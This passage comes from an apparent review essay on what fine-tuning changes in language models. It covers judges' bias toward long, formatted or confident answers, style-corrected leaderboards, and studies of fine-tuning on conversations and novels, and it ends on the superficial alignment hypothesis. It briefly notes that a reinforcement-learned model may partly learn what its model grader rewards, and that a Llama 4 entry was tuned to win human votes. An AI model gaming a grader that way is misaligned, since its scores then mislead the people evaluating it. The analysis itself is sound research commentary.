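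The raters also judged answers to different questions from those in the tests, so the study doesn't directly show that people accepted wrong answers because of their style. To show that, researchers need to control the errors, as Wu and Aji did in *Style Over Substance*. They gave crowd workers, experts and language models answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

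*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested people who couldn't check the answers for themselves. High-school graduates judged whether an AI model's answers to hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam were right, and were paid extra for judging correctly. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer, and others also saw an explanation arguing that it was correct.

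The explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from about 53% to 58%, as calculated from the researchers' accuracy figures. The researchers conclude that explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but each group had only 25 people, so the rise for wrong answers could be due to chance. A third group saw arguments both for and against the answer, and accepted 68% of the right answers and about 47% of the wrong ones.

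Other experiments support the broader claim. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with how often the model was right. People overestimated its accuracy, especially when the explanation was long. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI model's prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding a persuasive explanation increased their reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so their decisions were no more accurate overall.

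A pupil is in much the same position as these participants, and a tutoring model would normally explain its answers, right or wrong.

### Length, layout and confidence

Better-educated raters also prefer longer answers. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), 89% of the people comparing chatbots had a college degree. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Raters also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may take the delay as a sign of deeper thought.

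In Huang and colleagues' human evaluation, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. This share rose from 57% when the answers were nearly equal in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long. The model that scored best on the mathematics competition came eighth out of ten with human voters. It wrote long reasoning that the voters couldn't see, and sometimes reached its word limit before giving an answer.

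A preference for length isn't always a mistake, because a longer answer may be more complete. To test whether judges favor the presentation itself, a researcher has to change it and keep the content the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) did this with five language models as judges. Each compared a plain-prose answer with a version that had the same content but used markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bold text and lists.

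On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. Two people who rated the same pairs chose it 57% of the time on average, though two people are too few to represent human taste in general.

Padding an answer to almost three times its length had less consistent effects. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models preferred the padded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. When Soumik cut an answer off partway, all five models chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

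Studies also disagree about whether model judges favour longer answers more than people do. For spoken conversations, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reports a length bias of 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for people. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B favoured longer answers more than people did, while two smaller models favoured them slightly less. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) reports almost no relationship between an answer's length and the judge's score, with correlations of at most 0.15. Developers therefore have to test a judge on the task they will use it for before trusting its scores.

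Confidence is a more serious problem for imitation models because they acquire it early in training. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that model judges tend to reward a confident, authoritative tone even when the content is wrong. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4's ratings of the imitation models followed the same trends as the crowd workers', although GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT slightly more than the workers did.

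Agreement between a model judge and human raters may therefore reflect only shared preferences. WildBench, in which a language model grades chat answers, matched the human ratings best among the tests that Huang and colleagues ran. Its rank correlation with those ratings was 0.95, compared with 0.10 for the mathematics competition. But *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that model judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model behaves.

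### Rankings that correct for style

Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, ranks models by having visitors compare two anonymous answers. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a way to correct the ranking for style. The standard method gives each model a strength, β, and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. Their version adds a term for the difference in style:

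$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference in style between the two answers is z, and γ is the weight voters give to that difference. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the two answers' combined tokens. A 20-token difference therefore gives a z of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

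Suppose two models are equally strong, γ is 1.5, and model A writes 300 tokens while model B writes 100. Then z is 0.5, and the formula predicts A will win 68% of the votes. The ordinary ranking would count those wins toward A's strength, while the corrected ranking counts them as an effect of length. The actual method estimates all the strengths and style weights together from the votes, and adjusts for headings, bold text and lists as well as length.

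Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The corrected ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025. A month earlier, Arena said that a version of Llama 4 entered by Meta was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

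Scores corrected for style don't necessarily measure knowledge. Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. If better models tend to write longer answers because they have more to say, the correction removes some of their real advantage.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) checked this in *What Wins a Vote?* with about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar website run by the French government. Even after they accounted for length and other features, answers with more bold text were more likely to win. Correcting the ranking for all these features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but didn't bring it closer to tests of ability. For the 38 models with a score on a broad index of capabilities, the correlation between ranking and score was 0.72 before correction, 0.70 after correcting for formatting and 0.64 after correcting for everything. These differences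 are small enough to be due to chance. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and corrected rankings together.

They also found that bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. A difference of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 16% better odds of winning after a single question, but only 3% after two or more. People may rely less on formatting once they have seen how a model handles follow-up questions. But people chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways. If the effect is real, single replies are a poor basis for judging a tutoring model, because raters would give more weight to formatting than a pupil would over a whole lesson.

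Huang and colleagues then gave their ten AI agents the votes on their models and three more days of training. One model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the model made up most of the gap behind NVIDIA's chat model, even in the ranking corrected for style. Either the longer answers were more useful or the correction missed part of the effect of length. Across all ten models, scores on the tests of ability barely changed, and the models that gained most with voters weren't the ones that gained most on the tests. As in 2023, people's opinion of a model could improve a lot with little change in its abilities.

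### Seeming expert on request

One word in the prompt can change how expert a model seems, without any fine-tuning. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to be concise, friendly, expert or to show one of nine other traits. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, compared each reply with one written without the instruction. If the instruction made no difference, each reply would win half the time.

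When a model was told to be concise, the judge found its reply more expert than the ordinary one in only 26% of comparisons, and more helpful in only 23%. Telling a model to be expert usually made its replies longer. With Llama 3 8B, adding "expert" to "concise" raised the share of comparisons in which the judge found the reply more expert than the ordinary one from 28% to 71%, but lowered the share in which it found the reply more concise from 81% to 48%.

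The experiment used single replies and a small model as the judge, so real users might react differently. It also didn't test whether the replies were correct. The concise replies may have seemed less expert because they left out useful information, or because the judge treated length as a sign of expertise. But the underlying model was the same in every case, so the change in apparent expertise can't have come from the model learning anything.

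When a pupil answers 99, "What is 6 times 9?" may be the tutor's most expert reply, but it is five words long and displays no knowledge. A judge that rates longer replies as more expert would probably score a full worked solution higher. If a developer used that judge to choose training examples, or to decide when training had succeeded, the resulting tutor could seem more expert but give pupils less chance to find their own mistakes.

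## What does fine-tuning on human conversations and writing change?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT tends to answer everyone similarly, which may make it easier to copy than a person. Human conversations contain private references, changes of mood and, in professional work, decisions that nobody explains. Models fine-tuned on these conversations usually show a clear change in style, but it is harder to tell whether they also gain knowledge, partly because many of the experiments don't test for it.

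### Copying a friend's messages

*REALTALK* (Lee, Maharana and colleagues, 2025) collected messages from ten Americans aged 18 to 25, who chatted in pairs for 16 to 21 days. They weren't experts, and they talked about their days, their interests and films. Each person had two long conversations with different partners. The researchers fine-tuned a separate model for each person on one conversation, then had it write that person's messages in the other, so a good score couldn't come from memorising the test conversation.

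Language models labelled every real and generated message. The labels included one for reflecting on one's own thoughts or feelings and one for grounding, which means asking or checking something so that both people understand each other. In the first four rows below, the score is the share of messages on which the model's label matched the person's.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
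|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Grounding | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Emotion (11 categories) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Difference in empathy score, out of 6 (lower is closer) | 1.80 | 1.24 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The changes in the last two rows were not statistically significant, and one person accounts for the whole rise in BERTScore, from 0.57 to 0.77. Lee and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning captured each person's style but left the content of the messages largely unchanged.

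In the eight conversations with published figures, people reflected in only 3% to 14% of their messages, so a model that never reflected would match them at least 86% of the time. That is better than the fine-tuned models' score of 77%. The untuned model evidently reflected far too often, and fine-tuning reduced this.

Grounding shows the same pattern. One participant used it in only 4% of messages. The untuned model matched this person 25% of the time, so it used grounding in at least 71% of its messages. Fine-tuning raised the match to 72%, but the model still used grounding in at least 24% of messages. Three other participants used grounding in more than 40% of their messages, much as the untuned model did, and their scores changed little, by between −0.07 and +0.03.

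Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the model learning not to ask follow-up questions as chatbots do. A model fine-tuned on a different young American's messages might have improved almost as much. Testing each person's model on everyone else's messages would help check this, but Lee and colleagues tested each model only on messages from the person it was trained on.

### Why a wrong guess about lunch isn't ignorance

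Suppose a friend asks what someone had for lunch. The person replies "leftover pizza lol", and the model writes "just a sandwich haha". The model matches the tone but gets the content wrong. It is missing a fact about that person's day, not general knowledge about lunch, and training on earlier conversations could not supply that fact.

Many messages have no single correct reply. A person could answer a story about a bad exam with sympathy, a joke or a worse story of their own. A close friend would probably also do badly at predicting the exact reply. The experiment had no human guessers, so nobody knows how far a BERTScore of 0.78 is from the best possible score.

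Expert conversations are more constrained. For example, a sum has one right answer whoever the tutor is. But a model can help the pupil reach that answer in different words from the tutor's, so a low overlap in wording still wouldn't prove that the model can't do the sum.

Measuring knowledge requires questions with known answers. Lee and colleagues had annotators write 728 of these about the conversations, for example asking when an event happened. They used the questions to test the memory of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with the conversation in the prompt. They did not use them to test what the fine-tuned models had learned, so their evidence on fine-tuning is about manner.

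### Closer wording without better medicine

A doctor's reply can be wrong, so medical conversations allow a fairer test. In *When Metrics Disagree*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 7B Chat on about 5,000 exchanges between patients and doctors. They call these authentic transcripts in the abstract, but in describing the data they say that ChatGPT generated them from a database of diseases. If the data description is right, the model learned from ChatGPT's imitation of doctors rather than from real doctors.

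On 84 test exchanges, the fine-tuned model's replies were closer to the reference replies on all five overlap measures. ROUGE-1 rose from 0.18 to 0.22. BLEU rose from 0.003 to 0.022, which the researchers report as a 549% improvement, although 0.022 is still very low. Part of the gain may come from format, because the untuned model sometimes wrote the patient's lines as well as the doctor's in the sample outputs, and training on single replies would discourage this.

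GPT-4 then rated both models' answers to 20 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave the untuned model 2.80 for accuracy and the fine-tuned one 2.65, and also scored the untuned model slightly higher for helpfulness, relevance and comprehensiveness. Sun and colleagues call this a profound disagreement between the two kinds of measure. But none of these differences was statistically significant, and with 20 questions only a large one would have been. Style also affects GPT-4's ratings, as the experiments on judge bias found, and no doctor checked the answers. The study shows that a model's wording can move towards the reference without any sign that its medical advice has improved.

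### Terms from textbooks, warmth from therapists

A developer can also take knowledge and manner from separate sources. In *coTherapist*, Adhikary, Rawat and Chakraborty (2026) did this to build an assistant for mental health professionals from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. They trained it in stages and described how its behaviour changed after each kind of training.

Researchers first continued a language model's pretraining on about 800 million tokens of textbooks, lecture material and clinical guidelines. The model began to use clinical terms and define concepts accurately, but it sounded academic. They then used LoRA to fine-tune it on therapists' turns from counselling conversations, and it became warm and began to speak in the first person. Training on about 24,000 synthetic instructions and answers made the model's advice more structured, but the model lost some of its warmth.

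It isn't clear whether training for warmth reduced the model's knowledge. Adhikary and colleagues write that training on tone did not significantly degrade its knowledge, but they caution in their summary of the stages that the warmer model may lose some factual detail. They compared each version's answers to 100 clinical questions with a psychologist's reference answers. BLEU rose from 15.8 to 17.2 after the textbooks and to 18.0 after the therapists' turns. These scores don't settle the question, because an answer can move closer to the psychologist's through better information or through more similar phrasing.

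The clearest gain in accuracy came without further training. One version of the system looked up relevant passages in the textbooks before answering. The final version added steps in which the same fine-tuned model planned its answer, wrote a draft and criticised it. Twenty psychologists and psychology students, who didn't know which version had written which answer, rated the first version's accuracy at 2.1 out of 5 and the final version's at 4.2.

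### Learning a therapist's questions

Some of a therapist's know-how can be written down as questions. For *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (Sun, de Wit and colleagues, 2025), fifteen psychology researchers wrote more than 1,800 lines of dialogue to help people become more physically active. The scripts cover 26 topics and branch according to the client's answers. One question is how confident clients are, from 0 to 10, that they will reach tomorrow's step goal, and the next is why they didn't choose a lower number.

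Forty-three people each tried four chatbots. The first could only follow the scripts. The other three used GPT-4o: one had just a description of the topic, one was fine-tuned on the scripts, and one received the script's permitted next lines in its prompt at every turn.

| Chatbot | Scripted questions asked | Topics brought to a natural end | Users' motivation to change, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
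| Scripts only | 99% | 100% | 2.86 |
| GPT-4o, topic description only | 13% | 86% | 3.00 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 70% | 71% | 3.00 |
| GPT-4o, script in the prompt | 96% | 98% | 3.42 |

Fine-tuning closed 67% of the gap between the untuned model and the scripted chatbot in questions asked, so the model learned something more specific than tone. But it finished fewer topics than the untuned model did, and it did not make users more motivated.

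The chatbot with the script in its prompt did better than the fine-tuned one on four of the eight measures that users rated, including motivation and how well it seemed to follow the principles of the therapy. The other four showed no significant difference. The prompted chatbot could refer to the script, while the fine-tuned one had to rely on whatever it had retained from training. Still, if experts can write down what they would ask, putting their questions in the prompt may be more effective than training on them.

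The 70% also doesn't show that the fine-tuned model could judge which question a client needed. Users discussed the same topics as the scripts, so the model could have been repeating questions it had memorised.

### Asking more questions and asking better ones

Counselling models can learn a questioning style without a fixed script. *DiaCBT* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) began with 53 transcripts of cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts. Psychology graduates labelled the therapists' strategies, and language models used the labelled passages as examples to write new conversations. After expert review, the researchers kept 73% of the material. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on it and tested the fine-tuned model on 140 clients simulated by GPT-4o.

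After fine-tuning, the average reply shrank from 61 words to 31. In-depth questions, which invite clients to explain their thoughts or experiences in detail, rose from 2.75 per conversation to 7.41. A little under half of this increase came from longer conversations, which grew from 6.7 turns to 12.1. At the untuned model's rate of 0.41 in-depth questions per turn, the extra length alone would have brought the total to about 5. The rest came from a change in style, as the rate rose to 0.61 per turn and in-depth questions went from 62% of all questions to 82%.

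The model's score for guided discovery, which means helping clients reach their own conclusions, rose from 4.04 to 5.03 on a therapist rating scale with a maximum of 6. Its score for interpersonal effectiveness fell from 5.70 to 5.35. Zhou and colleagues present the model as better at this particular therapy and slightly weaker in general counselling skills. Because the clients were simulated, the results don't establish whether the model would help real people. Counting its in-depth questions also doesn't measure whether they were the right ones to ask.

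*Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to score the choice of question, using 2,000 real conversations in which a pharmacist has to find out what matters about a patient's condition and then stop asking.

The researchers split each conversation at every turn and had a language model read what came next and list the important information that the pharmacist went on to obtain from the patient. A question from the model being tested scored 1 if it aimed precisely at something on that list, 0.5 if it was relevant but imprecise, and 0 if it was irrelevant. The score therefore depended on what information the question sought, regardless of how closely its wording matched the pharmacist's.

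They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 1,600 of the conversations in two ways, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

| Training | Average question score | Questions with full marks | Stops when the pharmacist had enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 13% | 16% |
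| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.40 | 8% | 74% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.67 | 41% | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model better at judging when to stop asking questions, but it made the questions worse. The same happened with a 32-billion-parameter model, whose question score fell from 0.50 to 0.43 while its stopping accuracy rose from 52% to 87%.

Wei and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Two experts may need the same facts from a patient but ask for them in a different order. Supervised fine-tuning treats the next question in the transcript as the only correct one, so it penalises the model for asking now what the pharmacist asked two turns later. Reinforcement learning's scoring system credits either question. Both methods used the same conversations, so the transcripts contained more about what to ask than the model learned from supervised fine-tuning.

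The comparison favours reinforcement learning, because the researchers trained that model on the same kind of score they used to test it. Some of its lead may come from learning what the grader, itself a language model, scores highly. When the researchers removed the question score from training, the share of questions with full marks dropped from 41% to 19%.

A model trained by this method on a much larger dataset now runs in a medication service. Its conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as those in an earlier service staffed by people. That is good evidence that customers will buy from it, but not that it recommends the right medicine.

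### Conversations written to teach

The strongest evidence in this group that a model can learn content from dialogue comes from conversations designed to contain that content. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) draws on a book on teaching, the US dietary guidelines and a guide to recovering from a stroke. Bloom's taxonomy ranks learning goals from remembering facts to more demanding skills such as analysis.

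The researchers extracted recommended practices from the three texts, and experts checked them. After filtering, 36 practices remained for teaching, 55 for diet and 52 for caregiving. For each practice, GPT-4o mini wrote scenarios in which someone fails to follow it, such as a lecturer who takes weeks to return marked work. It then turned each scenario into multiple-choice questions and a dialogue of 20 to 30 turns, in which an expert helps the person understand the problem and plan a solution. The researchers trained three models on the dialogues, about 5,000 per subject, and then tested them on the multiple-choice questions.

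| Model | Teaching | Diet | Caregiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.2% → 18.5% | 15.9% → 17.6% | 29.4% → 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.8% → 67.1% | 54.1% → 56.2% | 63.5% → 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 62.0% → 69.0% | 56.1% → 57.1% | 62.8% → 66.9% |

All nine averages rose, but several gains are small enough to be due to chance. Before fine-tuning, Llama scored below the 20% and 25% expected from guessing in teaching and diet, so part of its improvement could come from learning the answer format.

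That explanation fits Qwen2.5 14B less well, since it was already far above chance and gained seven points in teaching. It was trained on conversations, so it had to apply something it learned from them to an exam. GPT-4o mini, which wrote the dialogues, scored 71.2% on the teaching questions, 63.2% on diet and 77.2% on caregiving. Fine-tuning closed 76% of the gap between Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o mini in teaching, 14% in diet and 28% in caregiving.

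The knowledge may be quite narrow. The questions and dialogues were based on the same scenarios, so a model could have seen a situation in training, along with advice on how to fix it, before having to identify the broken practice in the exam. There were also at most 55 practices per subject to learn. Matching a situation to the right practice still requires learning content rather than tone, but it is much easier than working out why a particular pupil said 99.

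These dialogues also differ from ordinary transcripts because GPT-4o mini wrote each one around a known practice and spelled out the expert's advice. A real teacher or dietitian may follow the same practice for years without stating it to a student or client.

Chen and colleagues tested style separately, in a study with 41 university teachers. The teachers engaged more with a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model than with GPT-4o mini, and discussed their own classroom practice in more depth. The two models differ in more than their fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may not fully explain these results.

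### Imitating novelists

The best evidence that fine-tuning can teach an individual's style comes from literary writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), writers from leading American creative writing programmes competed with AI models to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in excerpts of up to 450 words. The people and the models received the same detailed instructions about content, so they competed mainly on how they wrote the passage.

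Twenty-eight experts trained in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers judged the excerpts. They compared one human excerpt with one AI excerpt at a time, without knowing which was which. Some of the experts had also written excerpts, but they never judged their own.

The researchers first gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro only instructions and examples. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors. They reported odds ratios, which convert to the following shares of comparisons won by the AI excerpt.

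| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts: better writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better writing | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference on both questions. The AI excerpts won more than half of the style comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors, so the result wasn't due to a few authors who were easy to imitate. Imitation wasn't noticeably better for authors with more published text. The median cost per author was $81.

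As with the text messages, part of the change was that the models lost a chatbot's habits. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more likely Pangram rated a prompted excerpt to be AI-written, the less the experts liked it, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, they accounted for almost none of it. But the models also seem to have learned something particular to each author, because losing clichés probably wouldn't be enough to make a model sound more like Han Kang than a trained writer imitating her.

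Prompting did worse than fine-tuning here but better with the therapy scripts, probably because a therapist's next question fits in a prompt, while a novelist's style consists of thousands of small choices that nobody could list. A few sample passages convey only some of those choices. Sawant's prompted models had the same difficulty with bloggers' styles, and Lee and colleagues found that giving an untuned model more of a person's past messages didn't make it write more like that person.

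Chakrabarty and colleagues had readers compare the models with human imitators, not with new passages by the authors, so the contest doesn't show how close the models came to matching the authors themselves. The models also weren't asked to decide what an author would write about. The contest still tested a large part of literary skill, since choosing the words is much of what a novelist does well. But a tutoring contest with the same design would tell each model which mistake the pupil had made and what to do about it, and would test only how well the model worded its reply.

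## Does fine-tuning only bring out what pretraining put in?

Before GPT-4o was fine-tuned to write like Han Kang, its pretraining data may have included her novels or long discussions of them. Fine-tuning could have taught it her style, or made it use a style it could already produce. The same uncertainty applies to most gains from fine-tuning. The best-known attempt to resolve it is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which researchers have debated since 2023.

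### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a model's knowledge and abilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, the paper's word for the training that turns a base model into an assistant, then teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue an exam paper, a forum argument or a patient explanation, and on this view alignment teaches it to stick to the patient explanation. If alignment teaches only this, a small number of examples should be enough.

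"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested whether fine-tuning mainly brings out what a model learned in pretraining by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. Most came from question-and-answer forums and the how-to site wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers. They wanted varied questions but answers in a consistent style, so they removed forum answers that were very short, very long or in the first person.

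Crowd workers then compared the model, also called LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model fine-tuned from the same base on 52,000 examples. LIMA's 1,000 examples included no multi-turn conversations, but adding 30 handwritten ones greatly improved its replies in such conversations.

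This is good evidence that a base model needs few examples to learn to write answers people like. It is weaker evidence about knowledge, because crowd workers had also liked the models that copied ChatGPT, even though those models' factual scores had not improved.

### Which words change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They had a chat model answer 1,000 questions. At each word of an answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next word. With Llama 2 7B, the base model ranked that word first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.

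The remaining words were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or belonged to apologies and safety warnings. The base model would already have chosen most of the words that carried facts. Lin and colleagues also wrote a prompt containing three example answers in an assistant's style. With this prompt and no fine-tuning, some base models matched or beat their fine-tuned versions in the researchers' evaluation.

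Counting changed words can understate what fine-tuning does, because the base model predicts each word from the chat model's earlier words. Suppose a fine-tuned tutor has written, "Good try! Let's take it in two steps. 6 times 9 is". The base model will probably continue with 54, so the rest of the reply counts as unchanged. But the base model might never have split the problem into steps if it had written the whole reply itself. The count also treats all words equally, as the training loss does, so a changed fact adds no more to the count than a changed greeting.

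In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to models they had fine-tuned themselves, some with LoRA and some by updating all the weights. With LoRA, the word probabilities differed most from the base model's in the first 5% of each sentence, and the difference then dropped sharply, so these models had mainly learned how to begin a sentence. Full fine-tuning changed the probabilities throughout the sentence.

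Full fine-tuning seems to have taught the models more, but it made their answers worse. GPT-4 Turbo scored a LoRA model trained on 1,000 examples higher for factual accuracy than a fully fine-tuned one trained on 326,000. The LoRA model also did better on medical questions than a model fully fine-tuned on 52,000 medical examples. False details in the fully fine-tuned models' answers often came from training examples on similar subjects. Training with LoRA on 52 or 326 times as much data made no significant difference to any of GPT-4 Turbo's scores.

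Ghosh and colleagues limit their conclusion to the open collections of instructions and answers that developers use to build chatbots, and warn against applying it to fine-tuning in general. LoRA can teach facts with other data. Heimann and Jacob used it to train their legal model, which learned some of the facts in its training data.

### More data, better answers

If fine-tuning only selected a format, scores should stop rising once the model had learned the format. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data, up to 10,000 examples or more for some tasks. The tasks included coding, school maths problems written in words (a test called GSM8K) and questions that require combining two facts. Scores kept rising, roughly according to a power law:

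$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. Every doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor. If b were 5, that factor would be about 1.15, so a model that scored 40% after 1,000 examples would score 46% after 2,000 and 53% after 4,000. The law can't hold indefinitely, since no score can pass 100%.

The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors fell quickly and levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the models trained on thousands more examples.

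Another experiment used two versions of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. GPT-4o also compared the two models' answers.

| Measure | Trained on LIMA's examples | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Maths answers GPT-4o preferred | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Two-fact questions answered correctly | 21% | 36% |
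| Two-fact answers GPT-4o preferred | 20% | 57% |

On maths, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong 85% of the time. LIMA's original evaluation also relied on preferences, so it could have missed a similar weakness. But the judge preferred the more accurate model on the two-fact questions, so preference tests aren't always misleading.

Steady improvement doesn't prove that fine-tuning creates new abilities. The base model may already solve a problem some of the time, and thousands of examples may make it more reliable. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

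In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, published on Interconnects, Lambert accepts that fine-tuning mostly brings out what is already in the base model but denies that this makes fine-tuning superficial. He compares it to Formula 1, where teams start the season with a new chassis and engine, then gain a lot of speed by changing the aerodynamics. His own team raised the average score of the OLMoE Instruct model from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged.

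Lambert objects to LIMA, arguing that a few thousand examples improve a model on chat tests but often not on harder tasks. Base models can learn to write out long chains of reasoning by practising maths problems with reinforcement learning, and they then do better on many other reasoning tests. Lambert thinks it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new, and usually safer to assume it appeared in the pretraining data.

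The hypothesis therefore combines the claims that a model's abilities come from pretraining and that it takes very little training to bring them out. One claim could be true without the other, and Raghavendra and colleagues' results count mainly against the second.

### Measuring what fine-tuning has to add

Part of the disagreement arises because the original hypothesis doesn't precisely define words such as "knowledge" and "format". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis in terms of the length of computer programs.

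They define a task as a set of possible inputs, the probability of each and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of a task T at a score δ is the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \geq \delta\}$$

Sums like 6 × 9 + 2 have low complexity, because a few lines of code can solve them all. Maths problems written in words probably have high complexity, because the program must also understand the language. But a program that can call on a language model gets that understanding for free. The complexity of the task given a model with weights θ is

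$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

where P with the subscript θ is a program that can use the model, and the weights don't count towards its length. The first quantity minus the second is the information the model contains about the task. Suppose the shortest program that solves 90% of the problems takes up 10 gigabytes by itself and 1 megabyte with the model. These numbers are invented, but in that case the model would supply nearly everything the task requires, and fine-tuning would have to supply at most the last megabyte.

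The hypothesis then becomes that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model, but a short program can do them well if it can use one.

In practice, the programs are Python scripts with data attached. The data can be example answers to put in the prompt, examples to train the model on when the program runs, or the trained weights of a LoRA adapter. Standard software libraries don't count towards a program's length.

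The researchers compress the examples using the model itself, so text that the model predicts well takes up very little space. The compressed size is the SFT loss summed over the words, in bits. A tutor's reply therefore adds to the length of the program only to the extent that the model fails to predict it.

Only the size of the finished program counts, not the work of finding it. Some of the LoRA add-ons were trained on a collection of 395,000 maths examples, but only the size of the add-on is counted. A developer might therefore still need a great many examples to find a short program.

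### From half a kilobyte to six gigabytes

Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the experiment solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. More than half of that program was the Python code needed to run the model. A 151-kilobyte program raised the score to 78.4%, and much longer programs did not substantially improve on this.

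These results help reconcile LIMA with its critics. The model needs very little information to reach a fairly high score, but the next six points take a program about 275 times as long. Raghavendra and colleagues were right that a model can learn more about a task than a few examples teach it, even if a few are enough to reach that first score.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared two smaller models before and after post-training. They tried programs of many lengths with each version and recorded the best score.

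| Model and test | Best score before post-training | Best score after |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B, maths problems | 58.4% | 82.8% |
| SmolLM3 3B, following instructions | 49.6% | 70.5% |

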